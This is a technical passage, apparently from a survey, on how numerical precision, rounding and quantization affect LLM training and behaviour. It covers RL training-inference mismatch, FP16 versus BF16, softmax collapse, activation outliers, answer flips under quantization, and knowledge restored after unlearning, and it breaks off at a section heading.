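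Let μ(y) be the probability that the sampling program gives to an answer y, and π(y) the probability that the training program gives to it. Both programs load the same weights, so the ratio

w(y) = π(y) / μ(y)

should be 1 for every answer. In practice it is not. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) lists three kinds of difference between the programs: the precision they use and the points at which they convert between formats, their kernels, and the order in which they add. The sampler also produces one token at a time, while the trainer processes a finished answer all at once. Mixture-of-experts models have a larger mismatch, according to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because a tiny change in the router's scores can send a token to a different expert.

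For a single token, the ratio is usually close to 1. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared vLLM in BF16 with a training library in FP32 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05 for 11.5 per cent of tokens. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, so small differences build up. If the logarithms of the token ratios varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the logarithm of the ratio for an 8,000-token answer would have a standard deviation of about 0.9, and ratios of 2.4 or 0.4 would not be unusual.

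### Why the mismatch biases the update

The basic method, called the policy gradient, changes the weights in the direction given by

the average of R(y) × ∇log π(y), over answers y drawn from π.

R(y) is the reward, and ∇log π(y) is the direction in which the log-probability of y rises fastest. The formula requires answers drawn from π, but the sampler draws them from μ.

Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers, A and B, which both earn a reward of 1. Neither is better, so the average update should be zero. If the trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, the gradient for A's logit is +0.5 when the model picks A and −0.5 when it picks B. If the sampler uses the same probabilities, the average is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. If the sampler instead gives A a probability of 0.52, the average is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02, and training makes A more probable even though it is no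 better than B. Many systems first subtract the average reward from each reward, which removes the bias in this example but not in general.

Importance weighting removes this kind of bias, which taking more samples does not. It multiplies each answer's contribution by w(y), here 0.5/0.52 for A and 0.5/0.48 for B, which brings the average back to zero. However, a few long answers with extreme ratios can dominate an update, so developers often cap the ratio or discard answers whose ratio exceeds a limit. Doing so leaves some bias.

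### Training with identical arithmetic

Batch-invariant kernels, whose results do not depend on server load, can eliminate the mismatch. Thinking Machines used them in one of three training runs on mathematical problems, each starting from an 8-billion-weight Qwen 2.5-VL model. The company measured how far apart the two programs' probability distributions were, using the KL divergence.

Without any correction, the reward collapsed partway through training, and the loss and the divergence spiked around step 318. With importance weighting, training went smoothly and the divergence stayed near 0.001, with occasional spikes. When the sampler and trainer agreed bit for bit, training also went smoothly and the divergence was zero throughout. This third run still rounded its results, so the collapse came from the sampler and trainer rounding differently, not from rounding alone.

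*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) made a similar comparison using VeXact, a sampler that matches the trainer exactly. On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the run that used vLLM began to deteriorate after step 280, and its reward on test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534. In the first ten steps of training a smaller model with vLLM, updates moved the probabilities of 17.3 per cent of tokens in the opposite direction to the one the rewards indicated. This happened to none of the tokens with VeXact.

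A mismatch is not always harmful. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, reports a run on Qwen3-4B-Base in which exact agreement gave the same reward curve as the ordinary set-up but slowed sampling. Some developers now build for agreement anyway, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes bitwise agreement between training and serving as a design goal for its kernels.

### FP16 against BF16

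Another approach, which takes less compute, is to shrink the mismatch by rounding less. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed using FP16 instead of BF16 in both programs. This made the mismatch measured over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

The test of the effect on learning used 1,460 mathematical problems that the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, solved in 20 to 80 per cent of attempts. A sound training method should bring accuracy on such problems close to 100 per cent. In BF16 without correction, accuracy peaked at 73 per cent in one training framework and 84 per cent in another before collapsing. The only BF16 correction that remained stable reached 95 per cent, compared with 99 per cent in FP16. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, that correction scored 34 per cent and FP16 scored 39 per cent.

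The starting model did about equally well in BF16, FP16 and FP32, so the advantage of FP16 arose during training. Training in BF16 but sampling in FP32 also prevented the collapse, although sampling took nearly three times as long.

Qi and colleagues concluded that precision is the root cause of the mismatch. Later results support a weaker claim. In a test on Qwen3-4B reported in *Relax* (2026), FP16 reduced the average difference in log-probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016, and the reward became positive after about 15 steps instead of 30, but the final rewards were within 0.03 of each other. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes stable training in BF16, achieved by running the same small set of operations in FP32 in both programs. *Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that precision is the root cause and treats the mismatch as a failure of optimization that develops during training.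 It reports that adjusting the learning rate when answers suddenly grow longer keeps both the mismatch and the training under control.

The most direct challenge uses the same starting model and the same 1,460 problems. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, found that BF16 training collapsed only when a compiler, TorchInductor, optimised vLLM's code. Switching those optimisations off prevented the collapse and slowed each training step by less than 2 per cent. The collapse therefore required both BF16 and TorchInductor's way of arranging the arithmetic, at least in their set-up and the versions of vLLM they tested.

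### Updates too small to register

Nazemi and colleagues found that FP16 learned faster than BF16 even with the compiler optimisations off and both programs in exact agreement, so a mismatch between the programs cannot explain the difference. They attribute it to "weight sticking".

The training program keeps a copy of the weights in FP32 and adds each update to that copy. It then rounds the copy to 16 bits for the calculations. At the low learning rates common in this kind of training, one update changes a weight by about 0.000001. A typical weight in the model is 0.025, where neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. The FP32 copy has to move half that distance before the BF16 weight changes, which takes about 61 updates in the same direction, compared with about eight in FP16. After the first four updates, only 1.16 per cent of the BF16 weights had changed, compared with 9.21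 per cent of the FP16 weights.

Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers simulated versions of BF16 with 8, 9 and 10 fraction bits instead of 7. Each extra bit made learning faster, and with 10 bits the model learned at nearly the same rate as in FP16. In the second, they kept ordinary BF16 but used stochastic rounding. Under this rule, a value a quarter of the way from one BF16 number to the next rounds up one time in four, so on average the rounded weight follows the FP32 copy. Models of up to 30 billion weights then learned as fast in BF16 as in FP16.

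On competition problems, BF16 with ordinary rounding usually caught up later in training, so in these runs precision affected the speed of learning more than the final ability. Doubling the learning rate also closed the gap, but the model then drifted about 1.5 times as far from its original behaviour for the same reward. In early FP16 trials on a model with 397 billion weights, however, computed values often exceeded the format's range, and the program had to skip those updates.

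### How biased rounding made training fail

Rounding can also ruin training when only one program is involved. For more than two years, users had reported that GPT-2, an early language model, could train normally in BF16 for several thousand steps before its loss exploded. This happened with FlashAttention, which calculates attention in blocks to save memory, but not with standard attention. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure and replayed the same data in the same order while changing one part of the calculation at a time.

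Training still failed with a single block, so calculating in blocks was not the cause. It also failed when only the second layer used FlashAttention. Calculating just one product in FP32, the weighted sum of the value vectors from earlier tokens, prevented the failure.

The weights in that sum come from attention scores. To avoid overflow, the program subtracts the highest score before it takes exponentials:

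weight(t) = e^(score(t) − highest score).

The attention computation gives the token with the highest score a weight of exactly 1. If two tokens tie for the highest score, both get a weight of 1, and their values enter the sum unchanged. The computation later divides this sum by the total of the weights.

In the failing run, the values in certain coordinates were mostly negative. BF16 numbers are 1/64 apart between 2 and 4, and 1/32 apart between 4 and 8, so the sum of two values between −4 and −2 is either a BF16 number or exactly halfway between two. The usual rule for ties would round the halfway sums in each direction about equally often. But the FP32 running total also includes small, mostly negative contributions from other tokens. These push the total just past the halfway point, and it rounds to the more negative number. In one case, −4.70399 became −4.71875. When the sum of the two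 values is already a BF16 number, rounding drops the small contributions, but this causes only a small error in the other direction, so the stored results are too negative on average.

The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, multiplies this output by the gradient that reaches it and adds up the products to get one number per token, δ. In the affected coordinates that gradient was negative too, so δ came out too high. The resulting error in the gradient of one weight matrix is, up to a constant,

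the sum over tokens T of (error in δ for T) × (a matrix that depends on T).

The errors were mostly positive, so they didn't largely cancel as errors with random signs would. The matrices were also similar across tokens and training steps, so the errors kept pushing the weights in the same direction. The weights and activations grew until the loss exploded.

Qiu and Yao fixed this by subtracting a different number from the scores when there was a tie, so that every weight was below 1. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, because the later division cancels whatever number the program subtracts. In BF16, the model then trained for 600,000 steps without failing. Results were consistent on Nvidia and Huawei processors, as expected if the cause is rounding and not a particular chip. However, they studied only GPT-2 models, and other low-precision failures may have other causes.

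The original and repaired versions implement the same written algorithm, but only the repaired version produced a working language model. That difference exceeds any reasonable tolerance. Engineers had accepted the original as an adequate implementation, and they could not have discovered the problem from its equations.

### Softmax collapse

A third kind of failure can stop a network from learning without producing an error message. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round to zero at 113. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible sums and has to work out the others. Networks often show "grokking" on this task, which means they get every training example right early on but remain near chance on new ones until much later, when their accuracy suddenly rises. With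 small training sets, this delayed generalization usually requires weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

The researchers traced the need for weight decay partly to the way programs calculate the loss. Let m be the gap between the logit of the correct answer and the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. The loss, and its gradient for the correct logit, are

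loss = log(1 + e^−m)
gradient = 1/(1 + e^−m) − 1.

In exact arithmetic, neither the loss nor the gradient ever reaches zero. In FP32, adding a number to 1 has no effect if it is smaller than about 0.00000006, half the distance from 1 to the next number FP32 can represent. The term e^−m falls below this once m passes about 16.6. The program then calculates a loss of log 1 = 0 and a gradient of 1 − 1 = 0, so the example no longer pushes the correct logit up. The gradients for the wrong answers stay nonzero, because the program calculates them without adding a small number to 1 and then subtracting 1. Prieto and colleagues call this "softmax collapse", after softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities.

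The gap becomes so large because a network that already gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its logits, which doesn't change its predictions. Weight decay limits this growth. Prieto and colleagues found that without weight decay, accuracy on new sums stopped improving when the collapse began. The collapse began later when they calculated the softmax in 64 bits and earlier when they used 16. Setting the correct answer's gradient to zero stopped generalization in a very similar way.

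The first fix, StableMax, replaces e^x in the softmax with a much slower-growing function, x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. Networks trained on 40 per cent of the sums then generalized without weight decay, whereas with the ordinary softmax they had stayed at chance. The second fix removes the part of each update that only scales the weights up or down, and networks trained with it generalized without the long delay. These results suggest that logit growth causes the delay, and that rounding can then prevent the network from ever generalizing.

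StableMax changes the loss function as well as the arithmetic, so it does not isolate the effect of rounding. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, test this effect more cleanly by rewriting the gradient as −e^−m/(1 + e^−m), which is algebraically identical to the standard form but keeps the small term in the numerator, where rounding does not destroy it. On a related task without weight decay, the standard and rewritten versions learned alike in FP32 until the gap reached 16.6, when both got 61 per cent of new examples right. Accuracy then fell to 23 per cent with the standard version and rose to 85 per cent with the rewritten one.

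The fall was so sharp because the optimizer, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. While the gradients are close to zero, the divisor shrinks, so the next substantial gradient produces a very large step. Barron and colleagues note that gaps this large are uncommon in large-scale training. The threshold is much lower in BF16 (about 5.5), but the result applies mainly to small networks that continue training long after they have learned their examples.

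### An effect that precision did not cause

Some oddities in trained networks look like rounding effects but have other causes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why a few coordinates of a transformer's vectors hold values up to 20 times larger than any other.

The equations give no reason to expect this. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it through matrices, so rotating the vector and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the function unchanged. Large features should therefore be spread over many coordinates. One suggested explanation was limited precision. Adding large and small numbers loses digits, so a network might do better by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates.

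The team used a model with 200 million weights and vectors of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates were outliers. The team first suspected the normalization step, whose standard version treats the coordinates slightly differently from one another, but the outliers remained when they trained with a version that treats all directions alike. They then rotated the finished model, and its loss barely changed, so the model did not depend on particular coordinates even with rounding.

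Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the shared vector and the layers. These models performed essentially as well as the original, and the outliers disappeared from the shared vector. When every layer used the same rotation, outliers still appeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. If the network had needed the outliers to preserve precision, giving its layers unrelated coordinates should have reduced its performance.

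Adam was the remaining candidate after these tests. It scales the update to each weight separately, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates in which the program stores the weights. Elhage and colleagues considered the evidence against precision as the cause strong, but they blamed Adam only provisionally. A follow-up LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, contrasts Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, which does not scale each weight's update separately. Rotating a network's parameters, training it and undoing the rotation gives the same model with plain gradient descent but a different one with Adam. In a discussion of the work, Diego Caples says that a model trained with plain gradient descent has no preferred coordinates, though he does not know exactly how Adam produces them. Adam is part of the learning procedure, which belongs to the algorithmic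 level, so if it is the cause, training in a more precise number format should not remove the outliers.

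## How quantization changes a model's behaviour

Developers often finish training with 16-bit weights and then store each weight in 8, 4 or fewer bits. This step, called quantization, rounds the weights much more coarsely than BF16 or FP16 does. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 35 at 4 bits, which can determine whether it fits on a particular machine.

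A fair test of behavioural independence has to include quantized versions of a model, even though one could argue that they are irrelevant because quantization changes the weights, which belong to the algorithmic level, and so creates a new algorithm. Developers offer the smaller version as a replacement for the original, usually under the same name, and users expect the two to behave alike.

### Rounding to evenly spaced values

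The simplest method is uniform quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give a common formula for N bits:

Q(w) = s × round(w/s), where s = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

The step size s is the distance between neighbouring values. The program stores the whole number round(w/s) for each weight and a single s for the whole group. Suppose a group contains the weights −0.80, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. At 4 bits, s is 0.80/8 = 0.1, the stored numbers are −8, 3, 1 and 0, and the weights become −0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. At 8 bits, s is 0.00625, and the smallest weight becomes 0.0375 instead of 0. (If the largest weight were positive, it would need the number 8, which signed 4-bit integers do not include. Programs either cut it back to 7 or divide by 7 when they set the step size.)

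This rule, called rounding to nearest, limits every error to half a step, except when a weight is cut off in this way. The limit is the same for large and small weights, so the error can be a much larger fraction of a small weight. In the example, the largest weight was unchanged and the smallest became zero. Floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero, so their rounding errors shrink with the number. Quantization can also erase weight changes much smaller than a step, which is how it can restore knowledge that unlearning removed.

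A single large weight also increases the step size for every weight that shares that step. Programs therefore divide a matrix into groups, often of 128 weights, and give each group its own step size. Storing a 16-bit step size for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight. Many files also keep some parts of the model at higher precision, so the advertised bit width can be too low. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that mixed-precision versions of Qwen3.6-27B used 11 to 40 per cent more bits per weight than their labels indicated.

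### What GPTQ and AWQ add

Rounding to nearest keeps each weight close to its original value, but the model's behaviour depends on its layers' outputs. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, run sample text through the model to identify which errors affect the output. Neither method trains the model further.

GPTQ is designed to minimise the squared difference between WX and Q(W)X, where W is a layer's weight matrix, Q(W) is its quantized version, and X contains the inputs that the sample text produces. It rounds the weights in sequence and, after each one, adjusts those it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. It calculates the size of each adjustment from the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that here describes how the inputs vary together.

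For example, suppose two weights of 0.14 multiply inputs that nearly always have the same value x, and the step size is 0.1. Together they should contribute 0.28x. Rounding each weight to the nearest step gives 0.1, for a total of 0.2x. GPTQ would round the first to 0.1 and add the missing 0.04 to the second, making it 0.18, which rounds to 0.2. The total is then 0.3x, which is closer to 0.28x even though the second weight ends up further from its original value.

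AWQ protects weights that multiply large activations, the values a network computes as it runs. It multiplies such a weight by a factor before rounding and divides the matching activation by the same factor, which would change nothing in exact arithmetic. If a weight of 0.14 meets an activation of 10, the product should be 1.4, but rounding the weight to 0.1 gives 1. With a factor of 4, the weight becomes 0.56 and rounds to 0.6, the activation becomes 2.5, and the product is 1.5. Too large a factor could make this weight the largest in its group and so increase the step size for the others.

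### Activations that are far larger than the rest

Developers can save more time by quantizing the activations as well, because the processor can then multiply small integers directly. This is harder because a few activations are often far larger than the others. If one activation is 60 and the rest are near 0.5, the 8-bit step size is 60/128, or about 0.47. Everything between about 0.23 and 0.70 rounds to 0.47, and anything smaller rounds to 0. If the largest value were 0.7, the step size would be about 0.005, and the ordinary values would keep two useful digits.

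Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, showed that this problem grew with model size. They looked for "outlier features", coordinates in which values of at least 6 appear in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6 per cent of the tokens. Between 6 and 6.7 billion weights, the share of layers with such values rose from 65 to 100 per cent, and the share of tokens from 35 to 75 per cent. The change looks sudden when plotted against size but gradual when plotted against perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

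A model with 6.7 billion weights produced about 150,000 outlier values on a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six coordinates. Giving each token its own step size does not solve the problem, because most tokens have large values in those coordinates. Deleting the outliers does not work either, because setting their coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, while removing the same number of random coordinates raised it by 0.1 per cent.

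The remedy was to multiply the outlier coordinates in 16 bits and the remaining 99.9 per cent of values in 8 bits. On a model with 13 billion weights, plain 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 8-bit result for a model half the size. Handling the outliers separately and using finer step sizes for the rest brought perplexity back to 12.45.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described a rarer and more extreme kind of outlier. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 values in a layer's output were massive, and the largest exceeded 2,000 while the median was 0.2. The massive values occurred in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. If a value of 2,600 set the step size for 8-bit quantization, the step would be about 20, and every ordinary value for that token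 would round to zero. None of the coordinates with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B or LLaMA2-13B met the earlier definition of an outlier feature.

Setting the four values to zero reduced LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tests from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting them to their average over many texts left accuracy unchanged. The values therefore had to be large, but they acted as constants, much like the biases in a linear layer.

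### Attention heads that do nothing

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) offers an explanation for some of these outliers. An attention block contains several heads, each of which forms its own weighted sum over tokens. Sometimes it is best for a head to contribute nothing, but the softmax makes its attention weights add up to 1, so it cannot simply ignore every token. In BERT, an early language model, some heads put nearly all their weight on full stops, commas and separator tokens, whose value vectors were close to zero, so the weighted sum was close to zero too.

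For this to work, the other tokens' weights have to be tiny, which requires a large gap between attention scores. Normalization limits the size of the vectors used to compute the scores, so an earlier feed-forward block has to produce a value extreme enough to remain large after normalization. Because a softmax weight never reaches exactly zero, the gradient can keep widening the gap for as long as training continues.

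The team tested this explanation by replacing the softmax with a version that can produce exact zeros:

clip((ζ − γ) × softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1).

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, any attention weight below about 0.029 becomes zero and no longer passes a gradient back. BERT models trained this way had a largest activation of about 20, compared with 735 for ordinary models. After 8-bit quantization, their perplexity was 4.55, while ordinary models averaged 1,294 and varied greatly between runs. In 16 bits, the two versions performed almost equally well, with perplexities of 4.41 and 4.49. How well a network tolerates quantization can therefore depend on a feature of its algorithm that barely affects its predictions at higher precision.

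More recent work shows that attention heads can concentrate on uninformative tokens, known as attention sinks, without massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights, varying one design choice at a time. The standard model's largest activation was 3,818. Adding a second normalization step at the end of each block reduced it to 520, and normalizing only the attention queries and keys on the way in reduced it to 92. Both changes slightly improved perplexity, and the heads still used attention sinks about as often as before. The usual placement of normalization therefore links attention sinks to massive activations.

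Recent work has also clarified where massive activations arise and what causes them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they appear abruptly within one layer. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues found that a single input coordinate of one feed-forward block controls whether they appear. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) presents evidence from training that the optimizer aligns outliers with particular coordinates, which agrees with Elhage and colleagues' provisional conclusion about Adam. This is compatible with the results on normalization, since the architecture could allow extreme values to build up while the optimizer determines where. Some models may not need these values. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that suppressing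 them does not harm every model.

### Answers that change while accuracy does not

Developers usually judge a quantized model by whether its accuracy matches the original's. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, also counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. They compared 16-bit chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with versions quantized with six methods.

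One of the tests was MMLU, a set of four-option questions on academic and professional subjects. For Llama2-70B with 4-bit GPTQ, accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points and 4.26 per cent of answers flipped. From these figures one can work out what happened to the questions, as percentages of the whole test:

| | Quantized model right | Quantized model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 60.8 | 2.4 | 63.2 |
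| Original wrong | 1.9 | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Total | 62.7 | 37.3 | 100 |

The flips are answers that changed between right and wrong, 2.4 per cent in one direction and 1.9 per cent in the other, so they largely cancel out in the accuracy score. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the total to 5.88 per cent.

GPTQ changed 9.5 per cent of Llama2-70B's wrong answers but only 3.7 per cent of its right ones, because the probabilities of the top two options were closer when the model was wrong. The most probable option then led the next by 0.43 on average, compared with 0.76 when the model was right. Slightly more than half of the changed wrong answers became right, whereas random changes would have corrected only a third. This is probably because the right option had often been a close second.

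The table below gives MMLU results for two models. SmoothQuant, one of the methods, shifts some of the magnitude of activation outliers into the weights.

| Method | Llama2-7B: change in accuracy | Llama2-7B: flips | Llama2-70B: change in accuracy | Llama2-70B: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | +0.08 | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| LLM.int8(), 8-bit weights and activations | −0.30 | 4.15 | −0.55 | 3.32 |
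| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | −2.36 | 13.62 | −0.24 | 3.73 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | −0.58 | 8.26 | −0.45 | 4.26 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | −0.62 | 7.50 | −0.76 | 4.05 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.65 | −0.78 | 5.65 |

The highest rate, 13.62 per cent, came with a visible loss of accuracy, so it is a poor example of hidden change. In the 8-bit rows, quantizing only the weights changed almost nothing, but methods that also quantized the activations flipped several per cent of the answers. One would expect this if activation outliers are the main difficulty at 8 bits, although the methods differ in other ways too.

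Flips were more common on GSM8K, where a model has to write out its working. The 4-bit version of Llama2-70B's chat model scored 44.2 per cent, slightly above the original's 43.3, but 18.3 per cent of its answers had flipped between right and wrong. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, 4.7 per cent of answers flipped.

Some flips on a task like GSM8K may have causes other than quantization. Qwen2.5-3B's verdict changed on 19 of 100 problems when Du and colleagues switched only between BF16 and FP16. A fair estimate of quantization's effect would subtract the flips that small disturbances cause anyway. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that does this for restarts and for changes of batch and serving program. On MMLU, the flip rates of 0.26 and 0.60 per cent for 8-bit GPTQ suggest that such background flips were rare in Dutta and colleagues' set-up. Dutta and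 colleagues give no comparable figure for GSM8K.

It is also unclear how much flips matter to users. Dutta and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade replies to 80 two-part questions out of ten. The Llama2-70B chat model's score fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the method. But the 13-billion-weight model's score rose with some methods, by as much as 0.35, which the team attributes to noise in the grading. The team describes flips as a warning that the two models differ, which may or may not make replies worse on a given task.

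Later studies link flips to the model's confidence. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), Proskurina and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ lowered the probability of the true answer most where the original model had low confidence. This fits the margin explanation for rounding differences, but quantization changes the logits more than rounding does, so it can reverse wider margins.

### Reasoning at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

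Studies from 2026 mostly agree that 8-bit versions perform about as well as the originals, and that 4-bit versions usually come close, with exceptions among small models and difficult tasks. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), an 8-bit version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 4-bit versions made with AWQ and GPTQ largely kept their accuracy, and their reasoning stayed about as long as the BF16 model's. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy usually changed little on general tasks but fell more on reasoning tasks. Most of the losses on reasoning were under 4 points for Qwen3-30B at 4 bits, but Qwen3-4B lost much more on the AIME 2025 competition problems. AIME scores are unstable, so this one result is weaker evidence than the general pattern.

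At 3 bits, the method and model size matter more. On one benchmark, the 1.5-billion-weight model with 3-bit GPTQ still solved 71.6 per cent of the problems but wrote 32 per cent more text. A 14-billion-weight model with 3-bit AWQ lost 4 points on average, and its answers were only modestly longer. The extra text offsets part of the saving from quantization.

At 2 bits, models often fail to finish. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that they fell into loops, ran out of tokens and were less reliable at ending their reasoning. The effect was mild for Qwen3-32B and much stronger for Qwen3-8B. Longer answers came with larger losses of accuracy. The study on the 1.5-billion-weight model found the same correlation and suggests that the extra reasoning itself causes some of the errors. The correlation doesn't establish this, because a badly damaged model could both make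 more mistakes and take longer to stop.

### Facts, refusals and bias

Factual recall is also fairly stable until the bit width becomes very low. *Any-Rate* (2026) compared several methods on Qwen2.5-3B. On TriviaQA, three of them scored between 32 and 37 per cent at 3 bits but between 0.2 and 14 per cent at 2 bits, so the choice among them affected factual recall much more at 2 bits. On GSM8K, the same three methods' scores fell from between 35 and 41 per cent at 3 bits to less than 3 per cent at 2 bits.

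Changes in refusal rates can cancel out between models, much as flips cancel out. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) used 250 harmless prompts that a cautious model might mistake for dangerous ones. Across all the models, the share of prompts refused was 18.6 per cent in FP16, 19.6 per cent at 8 bits and 19.1 per cent at 4 bits. But 4-bit quantization raised the rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B by 22.4 percentage points and lowered it for Qwen2.5-1.5B by 15.2. Four models changed significantly at 4 bits, two in each direction, and none did at 8 bits. These models are very small, so the size of the changes may not carry over to larger ones. But the average over several models doesn't predict whether quantization will make a particular model more or less cautious.

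Bias changed more consistently in one larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. *QuantiBias* measured how often the model endorsed biased content in three versions with successively fewer bits. With reasoning off, the rate rose from 4.2 to 5.3 to 7.8 per cent, the last in a one-bit version. With reasoning on, the rates were 2.3, 2.3 and 3.0 per cent, so testing only with reasoning on would have shown little of the increase.

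Some comparisons find little effect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which tests whether models give in when a user challenges their answers, checked whether 4-bit weights had distorted its results. Qwen3-4B's first answers matched at 4 bits and full precision on 39 of 40 questions. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but one mismatch in 40 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13 per cent, so the check cannot rule out flips at the rates found on MMLU.

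### Training a model for its number format

The methods so far round a model after training. Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training, so the network can adapt to the rounding. As in 16-bit training, the program adds its updates to a high-precision copy of each weight w, but it calculates the output with the rounded value Q(w). With a step size of 0.1, if the copy is 0.33, the program uses 0.3 until updates raise the copy past 0.35.

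Ordinary backpropagation would never change the weights, because rounding is a staircase with flat steps, like Murphy's first function. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, calculates the loss with rounded weights but pretends during the backward pass that rounding has a slope of 1:

w ← w − η × (gradient of the loss with respect to Q(w)),

where η is the learning rate. This gradient is wrong as a description of the staircase, but the loss it starts from includes the effects of rounding. Training can therefore find weights that work well together after rounding, even if they would not be the best choice at higher precision.

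The text used for this training matters as well. A quantized model's early mistakes lead it into passages that the original would not have written, and training only on the original's answers does not teach it to continue from them. *Right On Q* (2026) therefore trained quantized Qwen3 models on their own answers. At 3 bits, the versions with 4 and 8 billion weights came within four points of their full-precision averages on nine benchmarks. At 2 bits, where methods without training did poorly, both beat the strongest competing method by more than 10 points, and the 4-billion-weight version scored higher than every competing 2-bit version of the 8-billion-weight model. Much of the damage at these widths can therefore be avoided without adding bits.

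Some developers now train a model for the low-precision format they release it in, partly because recent processors can multiply low-precision numbers directly. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their weights in MXFP4, and OpenAI used that format during the later stages of training. MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. Before scaling, each number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these.

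For a model like this, the 4-bit weights are the original rather than an approximation of it. Converting them to BF16 changes none of their values, but converting them to another 4-bit format can. For example, a uniform format with the same largest value of 6 would have a step size of 0.75 and would round both 0.5 and 1 to 0.75. In the definition of behavioural independence, the ideal result f(x) for such a model already uses the 4-bit weights, so their format is part of the trained algorithm rather than a detail an operator can choose.

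## Why quantization can restore knowledge that was removed

Quantizing a model after unlearning can bring back text that the model had stopped producing. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book or a person's private details. Developers use it because retraining a large model without the unwanted data would usually cost too much. They divide the data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. Ideally, the result behaves like a model trained only on the retain set.

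### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x. Gradient ascent instead raises this loss on the forget set, which lowers log p(x). Because log p(x) has no lower limit, this training has no natural stopping point, and it soon damages everything else the model can do.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the text becomes less probable. If r is the text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original, the loss is

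(2/β) × log(1 + r^β),

where β is a constant that Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1. The strength of the push on log p(x), relative to gradient ascent, is 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This equals 1 at the start, when r is 1, and falls to about 0.013 once log p(x) has dropped by 50.

Neither method protects the model's other abilities, so developers usually add a constraint that discourages changes that would disturb the retained knowledge. They either train the model on the retain set in the ordinary way during unlearning, or penalise the KL divergence between the new and original models' predictions on that set.

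Developers choose low learning rates for the same reason. Three common unlearning benchmarks use peak rates of 0.00001 or less, while Llama 3 8B's original training peaked at 0.0003. The weights therefore stay very close to their original values. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) found that gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set moved weights by 0.00003 on average and left 83 per cent of them unchanged.

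### What happens at 8 and 4 bits

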